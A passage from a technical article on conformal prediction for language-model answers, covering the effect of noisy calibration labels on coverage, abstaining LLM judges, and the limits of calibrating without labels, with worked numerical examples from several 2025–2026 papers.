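measured coverage = (1 − β) × true coverage + β × (average set size)/k.

If there are four options, β is 8%, the average set contains two options and measured coverage is 90%, then true coverage is (0.90 − 0.04)/0.92, or 93.5%, so random errors make the sets too cautious in this example. *SCOPE* (2026) found a similar effect in judges that choose the better of two answers and abstain when unsure. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped at random, the judges' error rate stayed below the 10% target, but they often abstained on almost every pair.

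These results offer little reassurance if the mistakes are not random. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that its correction assumes that the errors do not depend on the input once the true label is known. A judge that accepts fluent wrong answers probably violates this assumption. The model often gives such answers good scores, so accepting them in calibration lowers the threshold and makes the sets too small.

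### Calibration without labels

Without any labels, no method can give a useful distribution-free guarantee of correctness. Suppose a method uses only the model's outputs and the questions, each with four options. Its sets would be the same whichever options were correct, so a 90% guarantee would have to hold for every possible answer key. If we chose the key at random, coverage would equal the average set size divided by four. So the sets must contain at least 3.6 options on average, which is no better than using a random score.

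A guarantee is possible if the model's accuracy is known. Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, treat the model's top answer to each calibration question as if it were correct. Their proof relies on a lemma that is false in general, but the result for classification has a simple proof. The set omits the model's top answer with probability at most α, and that answer is wrong with probability β, so

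coverage ≥ 1 − α − β.

This is weaker than it looks, because returning the top answer alone gives coverage of 1 − β. In their test, a classifier sorted people into four classes by sex and weight with an estimated accuracy of 88.7%. At a 95% target, calibration with labels gave 95.1% coverage. Calibration without labels gave 86.8%, which is below the 88.7% expected from the top answer alone. Estimating the accuracy also requires labels.

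*Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrates on how much a response differs from the model's other responses. It guarantees that its set contains the model's next response, rather than a correct answer, with probability at least 1 − α. If a model usually says, wrongly, that Lincoln was born in Springfield, a set built around that answer can satisfy the guarantee. A further step of the method aims to make the retained answers more factual. This step needs no labels in use, but its calibration compares earlier responses with reference answers.
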